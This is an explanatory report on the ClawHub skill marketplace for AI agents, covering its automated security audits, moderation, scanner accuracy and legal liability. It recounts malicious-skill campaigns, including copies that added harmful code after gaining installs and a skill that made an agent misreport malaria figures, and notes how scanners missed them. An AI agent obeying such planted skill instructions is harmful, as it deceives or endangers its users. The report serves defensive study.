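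If the form is in order, the release becomes pending. Nobody else can find, install or download it until it clears the security checks. ClawHub refuses to publish a release if it is found to be malicious or if its checks keep failing or take too long. The rule used to be looser. In February, according to OpenClaw, ClawHub published skills first and scanned them afterwards. In June, OpenClaw said only that new releases "may" stay off the normal install pages until review finished.

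Several tools examine the pending files, and none of the steps requires a person to read the skill. TruffleHog looks for exposed passwords and keys. NVIDIA's SkillSpector and A.I.G, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, look for security risks and pass their findings to ClawScan, ClawHub's own audit system. ClawScan then uses a language model to reach the final verdict. The model receives a copy of the skill and the scanners' findings, and can investigate further. In July the model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026).

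ClawScan mainly tests for coherence. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, this means checking whether a skill's name, summary, metadata, requested access and actual content match what users would reasonably expect. A skill that needs a password or runs commands can therefore be acceptable if this is disclosed and fits the skill's purpose. The carer's schedule is coherent because it does what its description says. The model might still flag the line about doubling a missed dose, but OpenClaw's published criteria don't include checking medical advice.

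ClawHub can also hold back a release for reasons unrelated to its safety. OpenClaw's maintainers have built a diagnostic tool to investigate scans that timed out. One of their test cases is a skill consisting of a single SKILL.md under 8 kilobytes, so even a small skill's scan can time out. According to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, an author can check which stage a release has reached and whether ClawHub will retry it. If so, she doesn't need to upload it again. ClawHub rejects some skills because they contain a type of compiled file that A.I.G can't yet inspect.

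### Audit status and risk level

Each listing carries one of six audit labels:

| Label | What it tells the user |
|---|---|
| Pass | ClawHub found no visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings before installing; the skill may still be legitimate |
| Warn | Take extra care, because ClawHub found a high-impact concern or a warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending | The audits haven't finished |
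| Error | ClawHub couldn't complete the audit |

The listing also has a risk level of Low, Medium or High, which describes how much power the skill appears to have when used as intended. The audit status, by contrast, is guidance on how the user should react. OpenClaw gives the example of a skill that publishes posts through the user's account, which may get Medium risk and a Review label even though nothing about it suggests malice.

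In practice the two scales overlap. ClawHub gives a skill a Pass only if it finds nothing above low risk, so a legitimate skill with broad authority is likely to get Review. A High level can reflect either great authority or signs of malice, and users have to read the findings to learn which. ClawHub leaves low-confidence findings off the public page, which keeps the page short but hides some possible problems that the scanners flagged.

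Of these results, only a malicious verdict blocks downloads. ClawScan gives that verdict, and neither SkillSpector nor A.I.G can override it. ClawHub's software interface uses different labels (clean, suspicious and malicious), and a suspicious skill can stay available. Search results include suspicious skills unless the search request excludes them. Moderators can hide a skill regardless of its scan result.

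### VirusTotal's part in the audit

VirusTotal had much more influence in February 2026 than it did by the end of the year. As The Hacker News described the original process, ClawHub computed a digital fingerprint of each skill and looked for a match in VirusTotal's database. If there was none, it uploaded the skill to VirusTotal for analysis. VirusTotal's role then shrank in stages:

| Date (2026) | VirusTotal's part | Source of the deciding verdict |
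|---|---|---|
| February | Its verdict could approve, warn about or block a skill | VirusTotal |
| June | Supporting evidence, shown with SkillSpector's findings | ClawScan |
| September | Supporting evidence, shown with SkillSpector's and A.I.G's findings | ClawScan |
| Late November | Not listed as part of the audit | ClawScan |

The June entry comes from ClawHub's *Security Audits* and the September entry from that month's version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*. ClawHub may still use VirusTotal, but OpenClaw no longer names it as part of the audit.

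A malware check may add little for some skills, as one ClawHub audit shows. *OpenClaw Security Auditor* covers a skill that inspects a user's OpenClaw settings and contains no programs. All 65 security vendors that VirusTotal consulted rated it clean. ClawHub's own review still raised a concern about the skill's misleading claim that no data leaves the computer, because the user's assistant may send that data to a language model in the cloud.

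### What the content rules cover

ClawHub's rules cover skills and how authors use the marketplace. The June 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans skills whose main purpose is abuse, deception, unsafe execution or infringing others' rights. Deception includes fake invoices, scam messages, impersonation, and misleading users about who owns a skill, what it can do or how secure it is.

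Under the rules on hidden execution requirements, an author may not disguise installation commands, leave out any mention of a password or key the skill needs, or write metadata that conceals what the skill has to run. These rules would have covered the February campaign, in which attackers used setup notes to get people to install malware.

OpenClaw prohibits authors from flooding the marketplace with duplicate, placeholder or machine-generated listings that have no real value to users. It doesn't ban machine-written skills as such, and it accepts large catalogues if the skills differ from one another and are accurately described, maintained and actually used. This leaves much to moderators' judgment, particularly when a catalogue is too new to have attracted users. Authors also may not inflate downloads, installs or stars with fake accounts, paid engagement or programs that repeatedly install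 the author's skills.

ClawHub's rules don't require the advice in a skill to be correct. In finance, they ban fraud and tools that spend money without clear human approval, but they don't cover an honest skill that applies the wrong tax rule. They don't address medical accuracy either, beyond a general statement that ClawHub welcomes content that is "useful, understandable, and published in good faith". The carer published in good faith, and anyone can understand her four lines. A moderator could argue that a dangerous instruction isn't useful, but the rules give no standard for judging instructions about medicines. ClawHub's moderators would find such a standard hard to apply without specialist help, which may be why there isn't one.

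### Reports, holds and bans

According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (May 2026), ClawHub automatically hid a skill once more than three signed-in users had reported it. Each user could have up to 20 active reports at a time.

By late November, reports went into a queue for moderators. Moderators must write a note when they confirm or dismiss a report, and can hide the skill in the same step. OpenClaw says that reports about plugins don't hide a listing or block downloads by themselves. It doesn't say this about skills, but its current moderation guidance no longer mentions the threshold, so the automatic rule has probably been removed.

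Under the old rule, four people, or one person with four accounts, could hide a skill before any moderator had looked at it, whether the skill was dangerous or just a competitor's. Reports now go into a queue, so a harmful skill stays up until a moderator reviews the report. In May, four users worried about the double dose could have taken down the carer's schedule without anyone deciding whether it broke a rule. A moderator now has to decide, and the rules give little guidance.

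After a serious finding, ClawHub can place a moderation hold on a skill or its publisher. It may then hide the affected skills, and anything new from that publisher may start out hidden. OpenClaw says ClawHub can lift a hold after confirming the finding was a false positive.

Some account penalties are automatic. ClawHub checks daily for signs that a publisher is abusing the marketplace. If the signs are strong enough for a possible ban, it can send an automatic warning with a deadline. If they are still that strong at the next check after the deadline, ClawHub may act against the account automatically. Weaker signs don't lead to automatic penalties. OpenClaw doesn't promise a warning in cases of obvious abuse. It also doesn't list the signs or say how long the deadline is, which makes the system harder to game but could leave an honest publisher unsure what to change.

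Banning an account deletes every skill it owns. Moderators can impose a ban, but only an administrator can lift it and restore the skills that qualify.

### How authors can challenge a decision

If ClawHub blocks a release as malicious, its author can download the stored scan results for that version. OpenClaw tells authors to fix the problem and upload the fix under a new version number. According to OpenClaw's *Troubleshooting*, owners can inspect their own skills while ClawHub is hiding them, and may find an explanation when they do.

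This works well if the scanner found a real mistake, such as a password left in a file, but less well if the scanner was wrong, because the author has nothing to fix. In May, owners in this position could ask for a limited number of new scans. Under the current process, they can also contact support and name the version in question. People whose accounts ClawHub has banned use an appeal form, which replaced an email address in an earlier version of OpenClaw's guidance. Both kinds of appeal go to ClawHub itself.

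### One version at one time

A scan result applies only to the files the scanner read. If the carer corrects her fourth line and publishes version 1.0.1, ClawHub runs its checks again, because the result for 1.0.0 doesn't cover the new files. ClawHub's moderation record for a skill reflects the latest version, so OpenClaw advises that programs looking up an older version check whether the record applies to it.

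Tenable, a security company with its own marketplace for agent tools, states on its listings that a review covers only the version it inspected. For example, *CyberAgents Exchange Submit* (2026) gives the review date and the exact saved version, and excludes "later changes to the repository".

In August 2026, Zenity Labs reported that attackers had cloned skills and listed the copies on skills.sh under names similar to the originals. According to TechRadar, the copies did nothing malicious at first, and the attackers added harmful code only after the copies had built up a good number of installs. A scan in a copy's first weeks could therefore have correctly found nothing harmful. The install count was also real evidence of the earlier version's popularity, but not of the malicious version's.

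A hosted registry has some protection against unchecked changes, because authors must upload a new version to change a skill. ClawHub checks each new version before releasing it. An index links to skills in public repositories, where authors can edit the files at any time, so a listing may still show an audit from before an edit.

A scan result can also become out of date even if the files stay the same, because scanners are updated to recognise more malware. In February, OpenClaw promised daily rescans for this reason. Its current documentation describes rescans that authors and administrators can start. But a rescan examines only what ClawHub holds. If a skill fetches instructions or programs from another website when it runs, whoever controls that site can change them without publishing a new version of the skill.

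### Copies already installed

When ClawHub removes a skill, new users can't download it, but its folder stays on the computers of people who already have it. In the August campaign, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, took down the skills that researchers had reported. People who had installed those skills were still at risk until they deleted them by hand.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either. The man with the blood-pressure tablets has a daily reminder that his assistant created with OpenClaw's scheduling tool. If he deletes the carer's skill, the reminder will probably keep running, because it belongs to OpenClaw and not to the skill. Any notes that a malicious skill has left in an agent's long-term memory will probably remain too.

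OpenClaw has a way to warn users about skills they have already installed. It records where each skill came from, and a program can request ClawHub's current verdicts on up to 100 installed versions at once. OpenClaw designed this for clients such as its own control panel, where a user could learn that ClawHub now considers an installed skill malicious. The user still has to open the panel and then remove the skill. The warning also wouldn't help with the medication schedule, because ClawHub is unlikely ever to judge it malicious.

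ClawHub can't contact everyone who has a removed skill, because people can download skills without signing in. ClawHub counts those downloads by internet address, so it has no names or email addresses for these users. OpenClaw can make a public announcement instead. OpenClaw's *Security* says it will publicly disclose a problem with the ClawHub service if, for example, malicious content reached users because of a platform failure, or if users need to change their passwords. A malicious skill that the scanners missed might not count as a platform failure.

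Removing a skill from one place also leaves copies in others. In November 2026, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* described an attacker who had been publishing harmful imitations of popular skills since July. The attacker's original GitHub account was gone, but the security company AIR Security still found 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of a whole repository that any GitHub user can make. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to add the malware to them.

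If an author deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves its name for 30 days, after which another publisher can claim it. Someone who reinstalls the skill from an old note could therefore get a different publisher's skill, unless the note includes the original owner's name. ClawHub doesn't release names in this way when it removes a skill for security reasons.

### Other marketplaces

The November campaign also reached skills.sh. ThreatRoundup and Zahn, in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, both reported that one of the malicious skills was still listed there after three independent security audits had given it a PASS. A skill that passes every audit stays up until somebody reports it. Vercel can act fast when that happens. Zenity Labs, in *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, thanked Vercel and Microsoft for responding quickly in August.

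SkillsMP does less, since it has no malware scan whose result could change.

The vendor directories control changes more tightly. Anthropic and OpenAI both check each new version before users get it, so an attacker who wanted to add harmful code later would have to get it past another check. Delisting a plugin from Anthropic's directory may also remove it for people who have already installed it. Neither index can remove files from a user's computer.

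### What outside researchers can see

Independent researchers need ClawHub's data to check its decisions, and in 2026 they lost access to some of it. Xiong and Zhang lost access to the public archive of skill files during their study. It was still unavailable on 19 July, so they had only a copy from 20 March. They also collected users' comments in March, but by June they could get only the number of comments on each listing.

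The loss limited what Xiong and Zhang could test. They wanted to compare scanner results with human judgements of exactly the same files. In June, 61,990 listings had usable results from all three scanners they studied. Only 276 of these, less than half a percent, had a latest version that matched the files in the March archive. The lost comments could have shown whether users noticed problems that the scanners missed.

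By late 2026, researchers had other ways to get some of this material. OpenClaw offers a bulk export of skill files to anyone with an access key, and outsiders can read the complete SkillSpector and A.I.G reports for a skill if ClawHub has kept them. In July, OpenClaw also described a public dataset of scan results that it updated weekly. Researchers who find a malicious skill can report it privately and propose a change to ClawScan's settings. The maintainers test proposed changes before adopting them.

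The export contains only the latest public version of each skill, without earlier versions or anything that moderators have hidden or removed. OpenClaw also asks outsiders not to copy hidden or blocked content by other means. There are good reasons to restrict access to malware, but a researcher who wants to know whether ClawHub was right to remove a skill needs a copy from before the removal.

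## How accurate automated screening is

A scanner can miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones. Recall is the share of malicious skills that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that it flags. A user who sees a warning mostly wants to know the precision, which is the share of flagged skills that are malicious. A scanner with high recall and a low false-positive rate can still have very low precision, because so few skills are malicious.

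### How scanners reach a verdict

Some scanners apply fixed rules, some combine rules with a language model, and some give the job to an agent that opens and searches the files much as a human reviewer would. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners in November 2026. Marketplaces run four of them:

| Scanner | What it reads | How it scores | When the test counted a skill as blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
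| ClawHub's own rules | Every readable file, for patterns such as password theft | Converts the matches into clean, suspicious or malicious | The result is malicious |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | The files, and how data moves through Python and shell code; optionally, a language model reads the skill in a single prompt | Keeps the higher severity when rules and model find the same problem | Any finding is high or critical |
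| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | The files, using rules; optionally, three language-model checks on each file and a review of all findings | Adds up points for the findings | It recommends against installing |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G) | Whatever files its agent opens; the agent compares SKILL.md with the code, then reviews its own findings | Starts at 100 and subtracts points | The score is 60 or lower |

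AI-Infra-Guard gives no final verdict, so the researchers set the cut-off at 60. On ClawHub, ClawScan makes the final decision. All six scanners read a skill's files without running the skill.

A scanner's verdict can depend heavily on where its threshold is set. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* adds 50 points for a critical finding, 25 for a high one, 10 for a medium one and 5 for a low one, then multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill includes scripts. It advises "DO NOT INSTALL" at a score of 51 or more. A skill with two high findings therefore scores 50 and gets a caution if it is only text, but scores 65 and gets "DO NOT INSTALL" if it includes a script.

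One of SkillSpector's 64 patterns, rated critical, covers instructions that could cause physical harm. If SkillSpector matched the carer's line about doubling a missed dose to that pattern and found nothing else, her skill would score 50, one point short of "DO NOT INSTALL". But SkillSpector may well miss the line, since it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about medicines.

Skill-scanner and SkillSpector also use their language models differently. Skill-scanner's model can add findings or raise their severity, but it can't remove anything the rules have found, so it can't reduce false alarms. SkillSpector's model reviews the rules' findings and discards those it can't confirm, which can remove correct findings as well as false alarms.

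### The November 2026 test

Yang and colleagues used 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Their abstract gives the total as 1,147, but the tables add up to 1,477. Only 243 of the malicious skills and 53 of the benign ones came from collections of skills found on public registries. Dataset builders made the other 643 malicious skills for testing.

The two scanners that no marketplace runs are skillscan-security, which uses only rules, and skill-vetter, a ClawHub skill that contains instructions for a coding agent to review other skills. The table leaves out results with a third language model, DeepSeek-V4.

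| Scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly blocked | Time per skill | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | None | 7.4% | 0% | 0.05 s | None |
| skillscan-security | None | 85.1% | 50.4% | 25 s | None |
| skill-scanner | None | 36.1% | 12.0% | 4 s | None |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | 69 s | $0.0004 |
| SkillSpector | None | 52.0% | 17.3% | 1 s | None |
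| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% | 160 s | $0.003 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | 21 s | $0.16 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 87.5% | 13.6% | 116 s | $0.005 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | 110 s | $0.55 |
| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | 78 s | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | 70 s | $0.51 |

Adding a language model greatly raised recall. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 had the best overall balance, missing 62 malicious skills and wrongly blocking 37 harmless ones. Paying more didn't reliably improve results. Running skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 instead of Qwen3.6 cost over 400 times as much per skill, but raised recall by less than two percentage points and made false alarms almost five times as common.

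The 7.4% for ClawHub's own rules combines very uneven results. The results for each dataset imply that 61 of the 66 malicious skills the rules caught came from one collection of real-world skills, of which they caught 41.2%. They caught none of the 95 in the other real-world collection and almost none of the constructed ones. This would make sense if ClawHub wrote its rules with particular attacks in mind. The rules flagged none of the 591 harmless skills, which is impressive, but a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.5% would be consistent with that result.

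The test didn't include ClawScan, so none of these figures measures the accuracy of ClawHub's screening as a whole. It also didn't include the three scanners behind the audits on skills.sh, which run only as closed services. The figure for skill-scanner might have been better with an optional false-positive filter that Cisco's *Skill Scanner* documents, which Yang and colleagues don't list in their set-up.

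### Other tests give very different numbers

Yang and colleagues also tested skill-vetter on 154 malicious and 112 benign skills from a benchmark they hadn't used before. With Qwen3.6, it missed about 109 of the malicious skills, a recall of roughly 29%, compared with 93.0% for the same pairing in the main test. It wrongly blocked fewer than two of the benign skills on average.

A larger study also found that accuracy depends on which skills are tested. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined public datasets into 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills, and held back three whole sources for testing. Without a language model, skill-scanner caught 2.5% of the malicious skills from those sources and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones, while SkillSpector caught none and wrongly flagged 0.55%. These detection rates are far below the 36.1% and 52.0% in the November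 test, perhaps partly because the scanners received only each skill's main instructions, not its scripts.

A simple classifier trained on the words in the remaining skills caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the three unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones. When the test skills came from the same mix of sources as the training skills, it flagged only 9.4% of the harmless ones. The classifier had learned what harmless skills looked like in some collections and tended to treat anything else as malicious.

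A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of accuracy. *SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language-model judge made no errors on 78 malicious and 22 benign skills. But a judge that wrongly flagged 10% of benign skills would still have about a one in ten chance of flagging none of the 22. The same paper reports that detection rates ranged from 35% to 95% across four language models.

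Scanners that use a language model can also give different verdicts on the same skill. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on the same files. In one real-world collection, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of skills, SkillSpector on 57.4%, skill-vetter on 33.3% and skill-scanner on 16.3%. Overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because many of the changes cancelled out, but a harmless skill could still pass one scan and fail the next.

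### Why scanners make mistakes

Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings to learn what had caused the false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. In nearly half of these cases, the skill was using a service normally. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because the skill sent its access key to the company that had issued the key.

Another 19% concerned code that an attacker could in theory exploit, but in almost all of these cases the code used only local data or the scanner had misread it. A further 12% concerned a mismatch between a skill's description and its apparent behavior. Authors often write loose descriptions, so a mismatch doesn't establish malice, and some of the reported mismatches weren't real. Scanners also misread firm wording. When a skill included an instruction to move on to the next phase of a task without asking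 the user, one scanner classified this as an attempt to get around permissions.

In many of these cases, the scanner correctly detected that a skill was powerful but did not determine whether the skill's job required that power.

Some false alarms might be useful to a user. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill because it had no risk warnings and didn't require confirmation before live trades. The test counted this as an error because the skill wasn't malicious. Yang and colleagues would probably class the carer's schedule as "risky", meaning honest but potentially harmful. When they checked the real-world collections, they left risky skills out of the test. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether scanners can catch honest mistakes.

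When rule-only scanners missed a malicious skill, they usually failed to detect the harmful part. Scanners with a language model often detected it but still passed the skill, which accounted for 64% to 90% of their misses. Some of these scanners rated the problem's severity too low. In others, the model rejected a correct finding during its own review, which happened in 324 of AI-Infra-Guard's 412 misses and 151 of skill-vetter's 177, counting each model's run separately.

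The model sometimes treated an instruction to mislead the user as a quality or policy issue rather than a security issue. A scanner that does this might pass a skill like the one VirusTotal found, which made an agent report zero malaria in Nigeria.

Stricter rules would catch more malicious skills but also block more harmless ones. One skillscan-security rule, which looks for undeclared network access, matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. The scanner would block all of these skills if a match on that rule were enough.

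Better instructions to the model can reduce both false alarms and misses. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter, based on their analysis of its mistakes, and tested it on fresh samples. In one sample of 150 harmless and 150 malicious skills, GPT-5.4's false alarms fell from about 66 to 9 and its misses from about 11 to 6. But on the unfamiliar benchmark, Qwen3.6 missed about 114 of the 154 malicious skills with the guidance and 109 without it.

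### The ClawHub audit

Xiong and Zhang compared the results that three scanners had given real ClawHub listings in June 2026. One used a language model, another used fixed rules, and the third was VirusTotal. All three had usable results for 61,990 listings, and they disagreed on 23,702 of these (38%). All three flagged only 446 listings, while the language-model scanner flagged 15,874 that neither of the others did.

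Disagreement alone doesn't show which scanner was right, so two experienced annotators judged a sample of 180 skills. They worked separately at first, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their differences. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag. The rates below estimate how the scanners would do on the pool of 276 skills from which the sample came:

| Scanner | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
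|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Fixed rules | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

An estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged also deserved a flag.

These recall figures aren't comparable with those from the November test, because "flag" here is broader than "malicious". The annotators flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person ought to review, for example about privacy or money. A careless skill by an honest author could qualify, and so could the carer's schedule if the annotators noticed the double dose. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malware, so its 25% recall here doesn't mean it misses three-quarters of malware.

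The pool of 276 also isn't representative of ClawHub. It contains only listings whose files still matched Xiong and Zhang's March archive, so it leaves out every skill published or updated since then. The scanners might do better or worse on those.

The published rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool deserved a flag, which is the main reason the precision figures look fairly good. Malicious skills are far rarer than that.

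### What a warning means when malicious skills are rare

Suppose a marketplace has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious. This is roughly the share that one large survey first reported, before a recheck lowered it. Suppose the marketplace also uses a scanner as accurate as skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 was in the November test:

- It catches 93.0% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 149, and misses 11.
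- It wrongly flags 6.3% of the 99,840 harmless skills, or about 6,290.
- It flags about 6,439 skills in total, of which 149 are malicious.

Precision is therefore 149 / 6,439, or about 2.3%. In general,

precision = (*r* × *m*) / (*r* × *m* + *f* × *h*)

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate, and *m* and *h* are the numbers of malicious and harmless skills. Because *h* is 624 times as large as *m* in this example, even a small *f* produces far more false alarms than correct warnings.

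In the November test, the same scanner's precision was 95.7%, because 60% of the test skills were malicious. NVIDIA gives a precision of about 87% for SkillSpector with a language model, which is in line with the November results. But this doesn't mean that 87% of SkillSpector's warnings on a marketplace are right.

| Scanner and model | Malicious skills caught, of 160 | Harmless skills wrongly flagged, of 99,840 | Precision |
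|---|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter, Qwen3.6 | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
| AI-Infra-Guard, GPT-5.4 | 138 | 8,490 | 1.6% |
| skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | 152 | 17,770 | 0.8% |
| SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 | 151 | 22,160 | 0.7% |

ClawHub's own rules would catch about 12 of the 160. All their warnings would be correct if their false-positive rate is really zero, but a rate of 0.5% is also consistent with the test results. At that rate, they would wrongly flag about 500 skills, and their precision would also be about 2.3%. For half its warnings to be correct, a scanner with 93.0% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.15%, roughly a fortieth of skill-vetter's.

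The scan is still informative. A randomly chosen skill has a 1 in 625 chance of being malicious before the scan. A warning raises this to about 1 in 43, and a clean result lowers it to about 1 in 8,400. A cautious user could reasonably avoid flagged skills when there are good alternatives, but a warning does not mean that the skill's author is probably a criminal.

The calculation may overstate false alarms, because some of the test's harmless skills were unusually hard to classify. The 53 from real-world collections were all originally labelled "malicious", and Yang and colleagues relabelled them benign after reviewing them. Such skills tend to contain things that look malicious. The results for each dataset imply that skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 wrongly blocked 9 of these 53, or 17%, compared with about 5.2% of the other harmless skills. Using 5.2% in the calculation raises precision only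 from 2.3% to 2.8%.

### SkillSpector's advice on ClawHub

Evidence from ClawHub suggests that the test may have understated false alarms, at least for SkillSpector. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% (about 38,700) of the 84,560 skills for which Yang and colleagues collected its results, but it wrongly blocked at most 22.2% of harmless skills in the test. The figures differ partly because a real marketplace contains many careless or ambiguous skills of the kind the researchers excluded. SkillSpector's version or settings may also have differed.

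ESET estimated that 0.33% of the skills in a different collection were malicious. At that rate, about 280 of the 84,560 ClawHub skills would be malicious. Even if SkillSpector had advised against installing all of them, they would account for less than 1% of its "DO NOT INSTALL" results.

SkillSpector's makers and ClawHub's operators would say that this judges SkillSpector by the wrong standard. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), who work at NVIDIA and the OpenClaw Foundation, describe its findings as advice about what a skill could affect, not as accusations or decisions to block it. Of the skills that ClawScan had judged clean, 32.7% still had such an advisory. One of them, which copies a user's meeting notes into local files, received the maximum score of 100. Koc and colleagues consider both that score and ClawScan's clean verdict correct because the skill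 is open about its access to the notes.

That is a reasonable use of the findings, but "DO NOT INSTALL" is a poor label for them. NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* tells people to block a release over a critical or high finding until somebody fixes the problem or formally accepts it, and recommends rewriting descriptions that don't match what a skill does. An author or a company's security team can follow this advice, but a home user can't rewrite a stranger's skill and may not know how to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

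The text of a finding can be more useful to that user than the recommendation. If the finding is that a skill reads saved passwords or sends data to an outside address, the user can ask whether the skill needs to do that. A weather skill, for example, has no obvious reason to read the assistant's settings file. Users without technical knowledge will find some of these questions hard to answer.

A "malicious" verdict can also need interpretation. ClawScan gave one to a browser skill that openly promoted ways to get around websites' bot checks. Koc and colleagues point out that the person installing such a skill isn't necessarily its victim. ClawHub may have good reasons not to distribute it, but they differ from the reasons for blocking a password stealer.

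### The case for scanning anyway

Automated screening can remove known malware quickly, even if most of its other warnings are false alarms. ClawHub's own rules take a twentieth of a second per skill and need no language model, so they could check 100,000 skills in under an hour and a half. In the November test, they caught two-fifths of one real-world collection with no false alarms. They would also stop an attacker from uploading the same malware under a new name, provided the copy still matched the rules.

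Koc and colleagues make a similar case for VirusTotal. Among 67,453 skills, ClawScan classified 206 as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of these (72.8%), but only 4.4% of the clean skills. The 72.8% isn't a true recall figure, because ClawScan used VirusTotal's result as an input and the published verdicts are automated. Still, antivirus checks seem to catch malicious skills that SkillSpector misses, since SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206.

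They conclude that marketplaces need several kinds of screening, because each tool examines something different. Simply combining the tools' results doesn't work well. A marketplace that blocked only skills flagged by both VirusTotal and SkillSpector would have stopped at most 14 of those 206. One that blocked every skill flagged by VirusTotal, SkillSpector or the fixed rules would have blocked 52.8% of the whole collection. Koc and colleagues think that running a skill in a closed environment and watching what it does would give the most accurate evidence, but would be expensive across a whole marketplace.

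Scanning with a language model can also be cheap, depending on the model. At the November prices, scanning 100,000 skills with skill-vetter would cost about $116 using Qwen3.6 but about $50,600 using GPT-5.4. Reviewing the warnings takes more work. At ten minutes each, the 6,439 flagged skills in the example would take one person about 1,070 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. Cisco nevertheless says that human review remains essential, and warns that a scan with no findings doesn't show that a skill is safe.

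A second automated check could shorten the queue. Holzbauer and colleagues compared each flagged skill with the rest of its repository for about one cent per skill. At that price, checking 6,439 skills would cost roughly $60. The comparison wouldn't work for skills that exist only on ClawHub.

Scanners' warnings are also much more reliable during an attack. Koi audited ClawHub in February 2026 and found that 11.9% of the skills were malicious. If a scanner with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% false-positive rate had checked the marketplace that week, about two-thirds of its warnings would have been right.

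## Who is legally responsible for a published skill

No court appears to have ruled on harm caused by an agent skill, and no regulator seems to have issued guidance specifically about skills. Lawyers therefore have to reason from rules for software, websites, books and consumer goods. Under these rules, legal responsibility is fairly clear when an author means harm or sells skills as a business, but much less clear when an honest amateur gives away bad advice.

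### The five parties

A person harmed by a skill could try to hold any of five parties responsible:

| Party | What it controls | What it often doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The skill's text, scripts and later versions | Who installs it, and with which host and model |
| Marketplace operator | Whether to list, label or remove the skill | Whether its advice is right, and what happens after installation |
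| Host maker | Which tools the agent can use and when it must ask | Which skills a user will add |
| Model developer | How the model tends to respond to dangerous instructions | Where an instruction came from |
| User | Which skills to install and what access to allow | What the text will lead the agent to do |

One company can have several of these roles, as Anthropic does.

An agent can't be legally responsible. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, every jurisdiction treats agents as tools and attributes their actions to their owners. That rule helps a stranger harmed by someone's agent, but not an owner who is the victim.

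*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "many hands" problem, in which no component seems solely to blame. In the medication example, the carer wrote the line about doubling a missed dose, ClawHub distributed it, the model passed it on and the man took the tablets, and any one of them could have prevented the harm.

The closest official work is *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), for which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials. Most of them thought contract law and negligence could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. They expected claimants to struggle with proof, and left open who should pay when everybody took reasonable care and the agent still did something unforeseeable. The paper's seven main categories of people and companies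 don't include skill authors. The nearest category is "tooling providers", who supply the tools that agents call.

Proof may be easier for a skill like the carer's, because the bad instruction is written in plain English. It is harder when a skill acts through scripts or has changed since installation. In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) imagines a finance team whose agent has forwarded a confidential attachment. Nobody can show which extension ran or what it sent, so the parties to the dispute have to guess.

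### What the terms of service exclude

Marketplaces place most of the risk on users and authors. In skills.sh's *Terms of use*, Vercel states that it doesn't own or host the skills or guarantee their quality, safety or correctness. It tells users to review SKILL.md and the source repository before using a skill. agentskill.sh excludes liability for any damages from using a listed skill. Agent Skills Finder's *Terms of Service* specifically exclude liability for lost data, money and credentials.

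Anthropic asks more of authors. Anyone who submits a skill to its directory must promise that the skill's ordinary use complies with all applicable laws. The author also agrees to indemnify Anthropic, covering its costs if somebody brings a claim over the skill or over users' interactions with it. The terms set no upper limit on these costs. Anthropic may test or remove a skill at any time, but accepts no duty to monitor it.

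A disclaimer doesn't always remove liability. EU product liability law prevents a liable business from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. US courts generally give disclaimers more weight, although the commercial code that most states have adopted presumes that excluding liability for injuries from consumer goods is unfair. The code was written for goods, so a court might not apply it to a downloaded text file.

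### EU product liability

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires a manufacturer to compensate people harmed by a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The directive covers products that a business first supplies after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May. National governments have until 9 December to put it into their own law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's parliament did so in October, and its law applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

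A skill that a business published in November therefore stays under the old rules, which date from 1985. It is unclear whether a corrected version published in January would count as a new product.

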